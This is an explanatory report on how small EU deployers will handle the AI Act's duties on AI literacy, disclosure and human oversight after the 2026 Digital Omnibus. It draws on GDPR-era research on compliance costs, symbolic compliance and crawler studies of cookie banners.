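# How small organisations will meet the EU AI Act's transparency and oversight duties: a forecast from the GDPR record

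## What the AI Act asks of small deployers

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. The Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It puts heavy requirements on high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, credit or education, and those that serve as a safety part of certain regulated products. Lighter transparency rules cover chatbots, deep fakes and some other generated content, and a separate chapter covers makers of general-purpose AI models. Everything else, which is most business software that uses AI, faces little beyond a duty to help staff understand the tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European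 Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. In force since 27 July 2026, it postponed the high-risk rules and softened some others.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the handling of personal data in the EU since May 2018, and it applies to organisations of every size, including village sports clubs. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so an employer that ranks applicants with software must follow both. The GDPR is also the closest precedent for the AI Act, because it gave technical duties to millions of organisations that had nobody on staff to carry them out, and there are now more than eight years of evidence on how they responded.

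### Providers, deployers and the size of a firm

The AI Act places most of its obligations on the provider, the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority for professional purposes. A dentist who uses a chatbot to write to patients is a deployer, while someone who uses the same chatbot to plan a holiday is neither a deployer nor a provider.

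A hypothetical logistics company has 40 staff and an annual turnover of 4 million euros. It uses a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries, an image and text generator to make brochures and social media posts, and software that ranks CVs when it hires drivers and dispatchers. It bought all three tools ready-made, so it is the deployer of each and the vendors are the providers.

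Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, uses the last case to show how a system moves between risk tiers. A small firm could make this change without noticing. Suppose the office manager lets the CV software lapse, pastes thirty CVs into the text generator and asks for the best five. The company has arguably turned a general tool into a high-risk system and become its provider. Article 25 normally requires the original maker to help the new provider with documents and technical access, but not if the maker has clearly ruled out high-risk use.

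The Act measures size by the EU's standard definition of micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which the Omnibus added to Article 3. A micro enterprise has fewer than 10 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most 2 million euros. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most 10 million euros. A medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to 50 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 43 million euros. The logistics company is therefore small. A municipality or a state school is usually not an enterprise in this sense, but it may have the same trouble. The term "small deployer" therefore covers a deployer of SME size, or a public or non-profit body of similar size, without compliance staff of its own.

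The Act's reliefs for small firms mostly help those that build AI. They include simplified technical documentation, a simplified quality management system and priority access to some regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments. A small deployer gets guidance, worked examples and some leniency on fines. None of the deployer duties has an exemption for size, so a 40-person company that uses CV software has the same oversight duties as a parcel carrier with 40,000 staff that uses it.

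### How many small firms use AI

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys enterprises with at least ten staff. In 2025, 20% of them used AI, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to the Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a digest of Eurostat's report by the telecoms group TIM, gives the 2023 share as 8.1%. National shares in 2025 ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania.

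An organisation's size matters about as much as its country. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) gives Eurostat's EU-wide split by size for 2024. The statistics offices of Ireland (CSO) and Latvia (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana*, 2026) have published newer national figures.

| Where and when | Small firms (10–49 staff) | Medium firms (50–249) | Large firms (250 or more) | All firms with 10 or more staff | Figures from |
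|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2024 | 11% | 21% | 41% | 13.5% | Eurostat, in Inzonex and Cyprus Mail |
| Ireland, 2025 | 17.2% | 28.6% | 57.7% | 20.2% | CSO |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15.3% | 28.8% | 62.9% | 18.5% | Centrālā statistikas pārvalde |

In each row, large firms are three to four times as likely as small ones to use AI. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the European chambers of commerce, found that SMEs trailed larger companies in AI use in every country studied between 2021 and 2025. Small firms in richer economies are more likely to use AI. In Germany, 23% of firms with 10 to 49 staff used it in 2025, according to Eurostat data reported in *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026).

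All of this is going out of date quickly. The share of German firms of all sizes using AI rose from 26% to 37% within a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland it rose by 17 points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Latvia, a late starter, gained 6.3 points. Unless these three countries are very unusual, the EU total for 2026 will be well above 20%.

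In a Eurobarometer poll from October 2026, 42% of SMEs and mid-sized companies used AI or algorithmic management (software that allocates or monitors work), and another 21% planned to. This figure is higher than Eurostat's but doesn't contradict it, because the poll asked a broader question of a different population. Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* adds that the use is so far limited and experimental.

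Eurostat's count leaves out firms with fewer than ten staff, which are the most numerous class. The common uses of AI are mostly not the risky ones. In Latvia the leading use is analysing written text, at 13.8% of firms, followed by generating images, video or sound, at 11.8%. In Ireland 10.8% of firms use AI for data mining, 9.3% for generating language, and 6.2% for automating workflows or assisting in decisions. Hiring tools would fall within that last group. So the typical small deployer in 2026 probably has a text generator and no high-risk system, and the longest part of the list of duties does not apply to it.

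### The duties and their dates

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, merges the old and new wording into one text. In that text, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive uses of Annex III, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as a medical device that a small clinic uses.

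| What the deployer must do | Who must do it | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff | Every deployer | 4 | 2 February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployers of such systems | 50(3) | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deep fakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest (with exceptions) | Deployers that produce such content | 50(4) | 2 August 2026 |
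| Follow the provider's instructions for use | Deployers of high-risk systems | 26(1) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it | Deployers of high-risk systems | 26(2) | Same |
| Keep input data relevant and representative enough, where the deployer controls it | Deployers of high-risk systems | 26(4) | Same |
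| Monitor the system; suspend it and alert provider and authority if it seems to pose a risk; report serious incidents | Deployers of high-risk systems | 26(5) | Same |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them | Deployers of high-risk systems | 26(6) | Same |
| Inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Employers | 26(7) | Same |
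| Inform people when the system makes, or helps make, decisions about them | Deployers of Annex III systems | 26(11) | 2 December 2027 |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and send the result to the authority | Public bodies, private bodies providing public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain, on request, the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects someone | Deployers of Annex III systems | 86 | 2 August 2026 on paper, later in effect |

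Public authorities must also register their use of an Annex III system in an EU database. Under Article 26(8), they may not use a high-risk system that its provider has not registered.

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty applies to a municipality that screens benefit claims with AI, and very likely to a small private school that grades with it, since education counts as a public service, but not to an ordinary private employer. The assessment must describe how, how often and for how long the organisation will use the system, which groups it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. A deployer may rely on an earlier assessment for a similar case, or on one the provider has carried out.

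National authorities handle enforcement against nearly all small deployers. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems built on general-purpose models, but that covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If the logistics company misuses a chatbot from a large American developer, it still answers to its national market surveillance authority.

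### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties for hiring, credit and the other Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus took effect six days earlier and delayed them by sixteen months. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year. The European Union's legislators explained in recital 40 that the technical standards were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

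The guidance is also late. Article 6 gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain which systems count as high-risk, but the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not come out until 19 May. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, it was still preparing guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers, and the final law includes Article 26 among the provisions the Commission must explain. For a firm without a lawyer, this guidance matters more than the date. Article 26 is about two pages long and relies on phrases like "appropriate technical and organisational measures", which a small deployer can't do much with until someone explains what they require in practice.

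The change to Article 4 already affects all providers and deployers. The original text required them to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Since July 2026 they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The legislators explained in recital 8 that the stricter duty did not suit all organisations and was a particular burden on smaller ones. The duty now concerns what the employer has done rather than what staff know, so circulating a one-hour video counts as a measure even if staff soon forget it.

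The measures must still take account of what staff already know, the context in which they use the system, and the people they use it on, so a generic video on the history of neural networks would be a poor fit for someone who ranks job applicants. Article 26(2) also did not change, so whoever oversees a high-risk system still needs competence and training. That requirement is demanding, but it applies to a much smaller group of people.

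A smaller amendment lets deployers that must carry out an Article 27 assessment refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for risky processing. The original Act required the AI Office to develop a questionnaire template for these deployers, and the Omnibus adds that the template must leave room for such references where relevant. The Omnibus also added a prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies to deployers only if they use the AI for the purpose of producing such material.

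### Three tools in one firm

The chatbot creates almost no new work for the logistics company. Under Article 50(1), the provider must design the bot so that visitors know they are talking to a machine. The company's own duty is under Article 4, towards whoever manages the bot. If the company had the chatbot built to order and runs it under its own name, however, it may be the provider, and would then have the duty to inform visitors.

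Article 4 also applies to the image and text generator, for everyone in the office who uses it. Article 50(4) applies only to some of its outputs. A brochure about pallet rates is not covered, because it is not text on a matter of public interest, but a realistic generated picture of the company's actual depot with lorries it does not own could well count as a deep fake. Article 50(2) makes the provider responsible for the invisible, machine-readable mark on generated files, and the grace period for generators already on the market ended on 2 December 2026.

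The CV software, by contrast, is probably high-risk, because Annex III names AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk. Although the company's manager makes the final choice, a tool that materially influences that choice may still be high-risk, as Angene (2026) pointed out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The Act exempts systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never if they profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal records is almost certainly profiling.

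Once the high-risk duties bind the company, it will have to do roughly the following. Someone must read the vendor's instructions and set up the software accordingly. A named person, probably the office manager in a firm this size, needs the training to judge a ranking and the authority to reject it. The company writes the job criteria and uploads the CVs, so it controls at least part of the input data and must keep that part relevant. The logs are probably on the vendor's servers, in which case the six-month rule covers only those the company controls. The company must tell applicants that software helps to select them, and the job advertisement would be the obvious place to do so. Staff who apply for an internal post also count as affected workers, so the company must inform them and their representatives before it uses the tool. If a rejected dispatcher asks why, Article 86 requires the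 company to explain clearly the software's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 27 does not apply, because the company is a private employer and provides no public service.

Article 50(3) does not apply to any of the three tools. If the vendor added a feature that infers applicants' emotions from video interviews, disclosing it would not be enough, because the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons.

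### The grace period for systems already on the market

The start of the high-risk rules on 2 December 2027 may change little for the CV software, because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before that date. The Act applies to the operators of such a system only if its design changes significantly from then on. The Omnibus postponed the cut-off from 2 August 2026 along with the rules, so the exemption also covers hiring tools introduced in the sixteen months between the two dates.

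The exemption protects deployers as well as vendors, so it covers the logistics company. The article that grants it refers to operators, and Article 3(8) defines an operator as a provider, deployer, importer or any of several others. Someone who read only Recital 39 of the Omnibus, which discusses certification and the provider's duties, might conclude that deployers must still comply in December 2027.

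The exemption is also wider than the phrase "grace period" suggests. Under Recital 39, it applies to a type and model of system and depends on when the first unit reached the EU market. A company that buys its first licence in 2029 is therefore covered if the vendor was selling the same unchanged product before December 2027. A redesign in November 2027 would not affect the exemption, because only changes made on or after the cut-off date count. The exemption has no end date for private deployers.

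Article 111(2) also affects duties outside Article 26, because it suspends "this Regulation" and names only the prohibited practices as an exception. This explains the odd entry for Article 86 in the table. The right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains it. But every hiring tool in use today was on the market before December 2027, so Article 111(2), read literally, lifts the duty to explain for all of them. A court might prefer a narrower reading that preserves the right. Until one does, a rejected applicant is better off with the GDPR, whose rights to information and, for fully automated decisions, to human intervention apply without a grace period.

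How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which covers changes to a system's purpose as well as its design. That definition is hard to apply here because it refers to changes that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system needs before sale, and a system from before the cut-off may never have had one. CERRE warned that frequent change is normal for AI systems and can trigger new duties. Fixing a menu surely does not change a system's design, but replacing the underlying language model may well do so, and few vendors will still be selling a 2027 model in 2030.

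The logistics company can't tell any of this from using the software. An update that it neither requested nor read about could trigger its duties under Article 26. Vendors have a reason to describe updates as minor, because a significant change obliges them to meet the full high-risk requirements. The company's best protection is to ask the vendor in writing when this type of system first went on sale in the EU and whether its design has changed significantly since December 2027.

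Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The Omnibus delayed the start of the rules but kept this deadline, which shortened the transition for Annex III systems from four years to thirty-two months. It is not quite clear how the deadline applies to a municipality that ranks applicants with the same general-purpose hiring software as the logistics company. The answer depends on the use the provider intended, which the Act defines by the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the provider advertises the software to municipalities, this one has until August 2030 to train an overseer and inform its applicants. The logistics company would still have no duties under Article 26 after that date if it used an unchanged version of the same software.

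## Why small firms comply differently, and how a duty becomes a symbol

A duty under the AI Act has no effect in the logistics company until somebody there hears of it. That person must then work out what it requires and find the money or time to respond. The company then changes how it works, produces something that shows it has complied, or does both. A large firm has staff for each of these steps, but in the logistics company they would probably all fall to the office manager, who also does the payroll.

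Yapp and Fairman (2006), in *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises*, examined these steps among caterers in England and Wales (about 80, judging by the counts). As well as questioning owners, they read each business's file at the local authority and inspected the premises. Their model of compliance, adapted from research on large food manufacturers, was a continuous cycle in which a firm identifies the rules, interprets them, changes its practice and keeps checking. The owners, however, thought compliance meant finishing the jobs the inspector had listed at the last visit. More than two-thirds waited for outsiders, usually the inspector, to find the relevant rules and explain them.

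### Hearing of a duty and working out what it means

Small firms can't rely on inspectors to explain the rules if none visit. Britain's workplace safety regulator found that many small firms see it as remote and often comply mainly for other reasons (HSE, 2016). IOSH, a professional body for safety specialists, found that subcontractors learned the rules from clients and main contractors, and that people brought knowledge with them from jobs at larger employers. A haulier that works for a supermarket chain may hear about AI rules this way, but a dentist probably won't.

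In June 2025, the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK) surveyed 651 entrepreneurs online, some of them self-employed. KVK's *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act* reports that half did not know the AI Act, 7% were well informed and only 2–3% were preparing for it. Three in ten already used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, so about nine in ten users or more were not preparing, although the AI literacy duty had applied for four months. Some of this inaction is harmless, since a self-employed person may have no staff to train. But among businesses with ten or more staff, 44% expected the Act to affect them, twice the share among smaller ones, and almost none had done anything about it.

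Knowing about the law would not be enough to prepare small firms for it. In early 2026 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed 194 organisations about the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Two-thirds had heard of the law before taking part, according to GRC Report's *EU Cybersecurity Survey Finds SMEs Aware of Cyber Resilience Act but Ill-Prepared*. But few of the SMEs had turned that awareness into practical readiness, according to EU Retail Platform's *ENISA SME CRA Survey Report* (2026). The GDPR readiness surveys collected in *Are we there yet?* (Sirur and colleagues, 2018) are a poor guide to small firms. In one of them, about 27% of companies had not yet started, but the budgets ranged from half a million dollars to over a million.

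Vaguely worded rules are easier to follow for firms that have lawyers. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, summarises interviews that Sirur and colleagues held with 12 practitioners. Large organisations found compliance "reasonable and doable", and their skilled staff could use the freedom to interpret the rules. For smaller companies without those resources, that freedom mostly meant extra work. The review also cites Norval and colleagues, who studied 15 British technology start-ups and found that the firms' efforts to comply were often misdirected.

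Food law had a similar open-ended duty. Caterers had to carry out a "hazard analysis", which meant identifying the steps in their work where food could become unsafe, putting controls there and reviewing them. A quarter of the businesses Yapp and Fairman studied had never heard of it. Roughly another quarter had a written plan, but only half of those had ever reviewed it, although the law required the review and not the written plan. Every business with a plan had received help from an inspector or a consultant. Inspectors often supplied a checklist, and the owners then regarded the plan as the inspector's.

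### The fixed-cost problem

Much of the work of complying is the same whatever the size of the firm. Suppose that the logistics company's office manager needs 60 hours to find out which duties apply to the CV software, read the vendor's instructions, and write a notice for applicants and a procedure for overruling the ranking. At 40 euros an hour that is 2,400 euros. An outside adviser charges another 1,600. If F is this fixed cost and n the number of staff, the cost per employee is F/n:

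| Firm | Fixed cost (F) | Staff (n) | Cost per employee (F/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family firm | €4,000 | 4 | €1,000 |
| Logistics company | €4,000 | 40 | €100 |
| Parcel carrier | €400,000 | 40,000 | €10 |

These figures are invented, and they understate the small firms' disadvantage by assuming that the carrier spends a hundred times as much as the logistics company. Even so, the carrier pays only a tenth as much per employee. Cost per hire may be a better measure, since the duties exist to protect applicants. If the logistics company hires eight people a year and the carrier hires 8,000, compliance in the first year costs 500 euros per hire at the logistics company and 50 at the carrier.

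The logistics company could pay four thousand euros, which is a tenth of a percent of its turnover. It would have more trouble finding 60 hours from someone who can read a regulation. Only about 20% of Yapp and Fairman's caterers gave money as a reason for falling short, whereas lack of time held back 54%, and the researchers suspected that "no time" often meant "not a priority". *Small business owner's capability to manage regulation and its relationship with compliance* (2011), based on interviews with 111 owners, argues that the burden of a rule also depends on how well the owner can handle regulation.

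Suppose a firm with 40 employees can buy a ready-made AI policy for 100 euros, or 2.50 euros per employee, and that doing so takes an afternoon. The policy is also the part of compliance that an outsider can most easily check. Buying it is reasonable for a small firm that wants to obey the law but doesn't know how.

### What the GDPR cost firms of different sizes

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, estimated the GDPR's effect on profits from the accounts of 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries outside the EU. They compared firms in industries that sell much of their output to EU consumers with firms in industries that sell little, before and after 2018. Among technology firms, higher exposure went with a 2.1% fall in profits and no change in sales, which suggests that the damage came from compliance costs and not from lost customers. The effect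 faded after about a year. (An earlier version, *The GDPR effect*, reported an 8% fall in profits and 2% in sales across all firms, and those figures still circulate.)

Frey and Presidente also say in their abstract that smaller companies bear the main burden, but the evidence for this is much weaker. For this test they added EU firms to the sample and counted a firm as small if it was below its country's average. By number of employees, small firms lost about two percentage points more than large ones. By total assets, only small firms had a statistically significant loss. By sales, there was no difference. Frey and Presidente advise caution because their database over-represents large and productive firms. It also contains only firms with patents, which excludes nearly all dentists and hauliers.

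*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a global cloud provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data. From this and other changes in what firms bought, the paper estimates that the law made data about 29% more expensive for the smallest fifth of firms, with the increase falling steadily to 14% for the largest fifth. Because data is a small part of most firms' costs, total production costs rose by only 0.08% in manufacturing, 0.16% in services and 0.62% in software.

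*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the heavier burden on small firms the robust finding in this literature. The direction is probably right, since two very different datasets agree on it, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Demirer and colleagues measured only costs that grow with the amount of data. They left out one-time expenses such as setting up a compliance system, which are the costs in the table above, so the true gap per employee may well be wider. On the other hand, their method can't distinguish a real cost from a feared one, so it treats a firm that deleted its customer list in a panic the same as one that paid for better security.

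Small firms themselves report spending very little. In *It may be a pain in the backside but* (2021), a set of interviews three years into the GDPR, one British owner's only cost was the regulator's "minimal" fee. Others could name little beyond a cookie-notice plug-in, while one larger company put data protection at 15% of its legal budget. By contrast, Demirer and colleagues cite survey evidence of $1.7 million in costs for small and medium-sized businesses. Part of the gap must come from different definitions of "small". The rest is harder to interpret, since low spending can mean either that a duty is light or that the firm hasn't carried it out. *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, a review of the field, lists uneven compliance among the main obstacles to studying the GDPR.

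### How symbols come to stand for compliance

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, is the classic account of organisations that show one thing and do another. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations set up many of their offices and procedures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Having them brings legitimacy, and with it funding and customers. When the expected structure gets in the way of the work, the organisation keeps the structure but does the work differently, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A school can have certified teachers and an approved curriculum while hardly anybody checks what happens in the classroom. This doesn't require bad faith, because everyone involved may sincerely assume that the certified teacher is teaching the curriculum.

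Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that the symbols also change the law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. These spread until they looked like what the law required, and judges began to treat them as evidence of fair treatment. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by pointing to such procedures. Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations bound by a law help to decide what it means.

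*Let's Talk* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book *Working Law*, identifies three conditions that favour a duty becoming a symbol: the law is ambiguous, nobody has a clear measure of the outcome, and intermediaries stand between the law and those it binds. The AI Act's oversight duty meets at least the first two, since there is no agreed measure of whether an overseer has the right "competence". On AI literacy, the legislators have gone further than the judges in Edelman's book, because the softened Article 4 itself requires activity instead of a result.

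*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applied Edelman's theory to privacy. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at compliance vendors, attended product demonstrations and webinars, and concluded that "toothless trainings, audits, and paper trails" were standing in for actual protection. In *Industry Unbound*, Waldman describes the people who write the policies and turn legal requirements into technical specifications as the front line of privacy law, because companies follow their version of it.

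Interviews can show how people think about compliance, but *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* comes closer to measuring how often practice falls short. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, which many firms used to send personal data to the United States. The study followed more than 2,500 apps from the Spanish Google Play store and found that their privacy policies diverged from their actual transfers of data abroad. It also warns that research based on firms' own reports may understate how many break the rules. The divergence is consistent with Waldman's thesis, but also with ignorance, since a two-person app developer may not know what a borrowed piece of advertising code sends abroad.

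### The case that symbols can work

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion about privacy professionals in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), for which they interviewed corporate privacy leaders in the United States and four European countries. They found that the best of these leaders in the United States and Germany had real standing in their companies and took part in decisions about products before launch. In France and Spain, the job had more to do with satisfying formal requirements. Their explanation is the opposite of Edelman's. They argue that open-ended law, together with an active regulator and the threat of bad publicity, left companies unsure what would be enough, which gave privacy officers more influence than a precise checklist would have.

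The two sides disagree partly because they talked to different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose firms with a reputation for taking privacy seriously and interviewed the people in charge of it. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers and found that the privacy chief's vision often hadn't reached them, so both accounts could be accurate for the same company.

Symbolic measures can also become real practice. Edelman accepted that an equal-opportunity office may start as a symbol, but it employs people, and some of them will take the job seriously. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested the idea on 708 American workplaces over three decades in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Diversity training alone did little to increase the number of women and Black employees in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible did considerably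 more, and it also made the training more effective. If that carries over to AI, naming someone to oversee CV software is more likely to lead to real oversight than a training video is.

Nearly all of this research is about large organisations, and it is unclear whether either side's mechanism would work in a firm of six. The hopeful version depends on an employed professional with some influence, which a small deployer does not have. Decoupling requires some separation between whoever writes the policy and whoever does the work, but in a small café they are the same person. A small firm can instead have a document that someone else wrote and the owner has never read, so it matters who sells or supplies that document.

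Most owners are not cynics, either. *Inside the black box of food safety* (2015) reports interviews with 29 food business operators who believed strongly in food safety but had just failed an inspection. Yapp and Fairman found few if any owners who coldly weighed the cost of obeying against the risk of a fine. Most lacked the knowledge and the management systems. One publican checked food temperatures with a finger. Yet 83% of the businesses also distrusted the inspectors and the rules enough to deliberately ignore some requirements, usually because they saw no link to safety. One owner who was told to replace a cracked floor objected, "I don't prepare food on the floor."

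Owners who had attended a seminar or received an advisory visit had put more of the rules into practice. Keen owners are more likely to go to seminars, so this doesn't prove that the advice caused the difference. Still, it suggests that when a small firm's compliance exists only on paper, explanation could often fix it. Explanation is less likely to help with a company that has designed its paperwork to keep regulators away.

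### Presence, function and effect

"Compliance" is too coarse a word for all this, because the caterer with an unread hazard plan and the one who uses it every day both have a plan. It helps to separate three levels. Presence means that the label, document or named person exists. Function means that it does what the law asks. Effect means that it changes decisions. A fire extinguisher in a café shows the difference, and each level has its own test:

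| Level | How to test it | Fire extinguisher | Hazard plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Look for it | It hangs on the kitchen wall | The owner can produce it |
| Function | Try it out | The gauge is in the green, the type suits burning fat, and the cook can operate it | It covers the current menu, and the fridge log agrees with an independent thermometer |
| Effect | Compare what people do with what they would have done without it | In a drill, the cook puts out a small fire that would otherwise have spread | The cook throws away chicken that would otherwise have gone out to a customer |

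An unsuitable safeguard can be worse than none. A water extinguisher next to a deep fryer would pass an inspection that only looks for an extinguisher, but a cook who uses it on burning fat will spread the fire. A named overseer who doesn't understand the CV software could do similar harm on a smaller scale, by leading applicants and managers to trust a check that nobody is making.

A firm can also achieve the effect without the document. A careful owner may check the fridge every morning and write nothing down. An inspector who looks only for paper will fail this kitchen and pass the one with the unread plan. Small firms are especially likely to be misjudged in this way because they do so much by habit.

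Effect is the hardest level to observe, because a lack of visible change can be a good sign or a bad one. If the logistics company's overseer never overrules the software in a year, the rankings may have been good, or the overseer may have stopped looking, so counting overrides isn't enough. A firm can test whether its overseer is looking by planting an error. It adds the CV of an obviously qualified driver, makes sure the software ranks it near the bottom, and sees whether the overseer notices. The firm can do this in an hour, but an outsider would need its cooperation.

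The whole GDPR record reflects what outsiders can observe. Anyone can check whether a website has a privacy notice, but almost nobody outside the firm can see whether the notice changes how its staff handle data. Cookie banners are a rare exception, because a researcher can click "reject" on thousands of websites and record whether the tracking stops.

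## Cookie banners: what the measurements show

A cookie is a piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads again later. Some cookies are necessary, such as those that keep track of a shopping basket. Others let websites count and profile visitors, or let advertising companies recognise the same person on many sites. If the logistics company uses Google Analytics to see which pages people read, its website sets tracking cookies, and the company needs visitors' consent for them.

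The ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law on electronic communications, requires a site to get consent before it stores or reads anything on a visitor's device that the service does not strictly need. The GDPR defines consent. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla, Santos and colleagues, 2024) lists seven requirements: consent must come before any data collection and be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous, readable and accessible, and revocable.

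A site may not set tracking cookies until the visitor agrees, and ignoring the banner doesn't count as agreeing. In Planet49 (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box isn't consent either. Refusing should be as easy as accepting, although national regulators disagree about whether both buttons must be on the banner's first page. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. A site that sets only necessary cookies needs no banner, so the cheapest way for a small firm to comply is to do without tracking.

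### How a crawler tests a banner

Researchers can check most of this from outside with a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, built one that works on any banner, whoever made it, and ran it on about 97,000 sites popular in 15 countries. It works like this:

1. The crawler opens a site from a German internet address and looks for a banner, meaning an element that mentions cookies in a sentence and usually lies on top of the page.
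2. It clicks through the banner and its settings pages. A language model sorts the buttons into accept, reject, close, save and settings.
3. It then tries each available choice in a separate visit, and makes one more visit in which it leaves the banner alone. Each time it also opens some of the site's other pages, because many cookies appear only there.
4. A second model sorts the cookies by purpose. The site counts as tracking only if at least two cookies are for analytics or advertising, so one misclassified cookie is not enough.

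If tracking cookies turn up on the visit where the crawler clicked "reject", the site has ignored a refusal.

The researchers also checked 500 sites by hand. About 91% of the crawler's reports of ignored refusals were correct, but it detected only 63% of the cases the researchers found. Its counts of violations are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. They are counts of potential violations, since a regulator would have to confirm each one before issuing a fine.

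### Presence: reject buttons have become common

In an early test published in 2020, Nouwens and colleagues looked at 680 popular British sites that used bought-in banner software. Only 11.8% complied, according to Bouhoula and colleagues.

The longest record since then comes from *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026), which covers 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. The sample was 11,364 websites with national addresses, such as .fr or .pl, from the 27 EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Nobody had tested these sites in 2018, so the researchers rebuilt old versions of them from two public web archives. They loaded each stored page in a browser, blocked its access to the live internet and supplied the missing files from the archives. They then ran an extended version of Bouhoula and colleagues' crawler on the rebuilt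 pages.

The share of sites with a detectable banner rose from 22% to 36%. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. That share grew fastest in 2022, after the French regulator penalised Google and Meta over this issue, and in the first nine months of 2024. Countries still differed widely at the end of the period, when 61% of Danish banners had a reject option but only 14% of Bulgarian and Lithuanian ones did.

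Archived pages give a lower bound on the number of banners. Many sites fetch the banner from another company's server, and if the archives lack one of those files, no banner appears. The archived copies also come from American addresses, and some European sites hide their banner from American visitors. In a hand check of 500 sites, the method found only 53.2% of the banners. The detection tool itself also misses some banners, and in Bouhoula and colleagues' tests it found about two-thirds of those without a reject button.

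The 30.66% figure is probably too low, because the archives tend to lose banners from bought-in software, which have a reject button more often than home-made ones. The error is less obvious here because a missed banner drops out of both the numerator and the denominator.

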